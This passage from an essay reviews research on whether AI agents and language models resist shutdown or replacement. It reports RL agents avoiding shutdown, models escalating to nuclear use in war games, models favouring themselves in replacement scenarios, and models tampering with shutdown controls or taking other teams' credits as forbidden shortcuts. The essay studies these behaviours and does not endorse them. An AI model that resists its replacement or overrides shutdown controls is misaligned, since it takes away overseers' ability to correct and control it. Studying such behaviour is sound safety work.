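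Newer work has looked for rewards that remove the incentive to resist shutdown. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley and colleagues trained agents to collect coins on grids where pressing a button delayed shutdown and so lengthened the run. They reduced the reward when an agent kept choosing runs of the same length. The agents learned to vary whether they delayed shutdown and still collected coins effectively within each run. Agents with an ordinary reward had no reason to vary their choice.

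These experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach an agent to avoid shutdown when shutdown reduces its reward and the agent has a way to prevent it. They also suggest that whether an agent learns this depends heavily on the reward and algorithm its designers choose. They don't show that an agent trained without an off switch would resist one later.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

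Large language models could in principle infer what shutdown means, because their training text covers computers, off switches and AI safety. But they first learn by predicting text, most of it written by people, so their training starts more like that of AlphaStar, which began by copying human games, than that of AlphaZero. Some developers then train them further with reinforcement learning, though seldom solely to win a strategy game.

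Even so, their behaviour in war games can look like a refusal to give up. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

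Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting line, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. The table shows the percentage of games in which each model reached each of three escalation levels.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
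| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 | 29 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war itself. Both of its all-out wars came from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's action with a more extreme one. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of a game.

Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier for models to learn than surrender, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Neither explanation involves force preservation, since starting a nuclear war does not protect a leader's army. Complete surrender loses the game, so avoiding it is like guarding the king in chess. The models' refusal to make even a small concession is more surprising, because a small concession would not have ended the game.

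GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline, but with one it won six of eight and escalated much further. This fits an agent that takes greater risks when it would otherwise lose at a known time, as the nearly ruined agent does with a few rounds left in the coin game. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may also have contributed to the difference.

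### Models that judge their own replacement

A more direct test is to ask a model whether it should be replaced. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 23 models 1,000 invented scenarios in which a company could upgrade from one AI system to a slightly better one. Each model judged every scenario twice, once when told it was the system already in use and once when told it was the proposed replacement. Each system's test scores were the same in both versions.

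Suppose the current system scores 70 and the new one 71. A model might reasonably recommend the upgrade or decide that one point isn't worth the trouble of switching, but it should give the same answer whether it plays the current system or the replacement. The self-preservation rate is the percentage of scenarios in which the model keeps the current system when it plays that system but recommends the upgrade when it plays the replacement.

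This rate was above 40 per cent for 13 of the 23 models. It ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4. The models often defended the current system by citing costs and risks that the scenario didn't mention, then dismissed the same concerns in the other role. The bias was strongest when the upgrade offered only a small improvement.

Migliarini and colleagues also asked the models to judge the systems as outsiders. In that role, the models tended to keep the current system when the difference between the systems was small and to favour the upgrade as the difference grew. Models in the role of the replacement answered similarly. In the most biased models, the answers that differed from the outsiders' came mainly from the role of the current system, so a habit of arguing for whichever side the prompt assigns does not fully explain the result.

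But recommending the upgrade had no consequences for the model itself, because the prompt had only told it to play a system in danger of replacement. A model that plays an incumbent may defend its position because incumbents usually do. Telling the model to accept replacement also lowered the rate for one version of Qwen3-30B from 76.6 per cent to 32.1 per cent. If the model had a firm goal of survival, the instruction should not have lowered the rate so easily, though it didn't remove the bias entirely.

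A low rate can also be misleading. In another test, with real models and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any challenger, including some with lower scores. It may have just gone along with whatever the prompt proposed.

### Taking shortcuts to finish a job

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested how ten models act in seven computer tasks, each with an approved way to finish and a shortcut. In one task, the model has to submit analyses before a virtual machine shuts down, and the shortcut is to tamper with the shutdown controls. In another, it has to save a training run that is about to be stopped to cut costs, and the shortcut is to disable the controls that would stop the run. Other shortcuts, such as taking cloud credits from another team, have nothing to do with shutdown.

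Earlier studies found that models often sabotaged a shutdown during a simple maths task, but follow-up work attributed much of this to ambiguous instructions. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues therefore stated the rules explicitly in most conditions and avoided dramatic threats. The models they tested took a shortcut in only 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none.

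They also varied the conditions, with 210 runs in each. The table shows the most informative ones.

| Condition | Runs with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route open | 4 |
| The same, but the prompt says success is critical | 4 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |

The last two rows come close to the first section's test for instrumental behaviour. The rules allowed the shortcut in both conditions, but the models almost stopped taking it when it no longer helped. Stressing the importance of success made no difference, but blocking the approved route made shortcuts about nine times as common.

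This is probably the best evidence in these studies that language models sometimes do such things for instrumental reasons. It is weaker evidence about self-preservation, since the table combines all seven tasks and many of the shortcuts involved budgets or maintenance rules. Even in the shutdown tasks, the models were trying to keep a machine or training run going so they could finish a job. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records and found that models usually tried the approved route first. They found no direct evidence of coherent planning against the users.

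### Learned from rewards or copied from people

Human writing is full of people who fear death, officials who defend their jobs, leaders who refuse to surrender and fictional computers that resist being switched off. A model trained to predict this text can reproduce such behaviour without having learned that survival helps it achieve anything. By the standard used here, even clear resistance to shutdown by a language model would therefore not count as unprompted.

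The results on shortcuts don't rule out imitation either. People also tend to take shortcuts when these are useful and the official route is blocked, so a good imitation of people would show the same pattern. A model that copied only dramatic stories about AI might instead break the rules even when it gained nothing.

Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning would be more informative, as it would be with AlphaStar. Migliarini and colleagues offer a rough version of this comparison. The version of Qwen3-30B that learned to reason through reinforcement learning had a self-preservation rate of 33.2 per cent, compared with 76.6 per cent for the ordinary version. If this kind of training had created the bias, we would expect the reasoning version to have the higher rate. However, its rate varied widely between runs. It also fell further when the prompt mentioned an evaluation,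 so some of the difference may come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

Two projects from 2025, *SPIRAL* and *Play to Generalize*, reported that training language models with reinforcement learning on games such as simplified poker and Snake improved their mathematical reasoning. So some of what a model learns from a game can carry over to other tasks, but these tests measured ability, not how a model responds to shutdown.

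The same method could test the inference directly. Researchers could train two copies of one language model on different strategy games, rewarding only wins. Keeping units alive would help the player win one game, while sacrificing them would help in the other. Both copies would have learned from the same human text beforehand, so imitation alone could not explain a difference in their behavior. If the first copy then resisted shutdown more often in unrelated tasks, the habit of preserving forces would have carried over to preserving the program itself. If both copies resisted equally often, the habit probably did not extend beyond the game.
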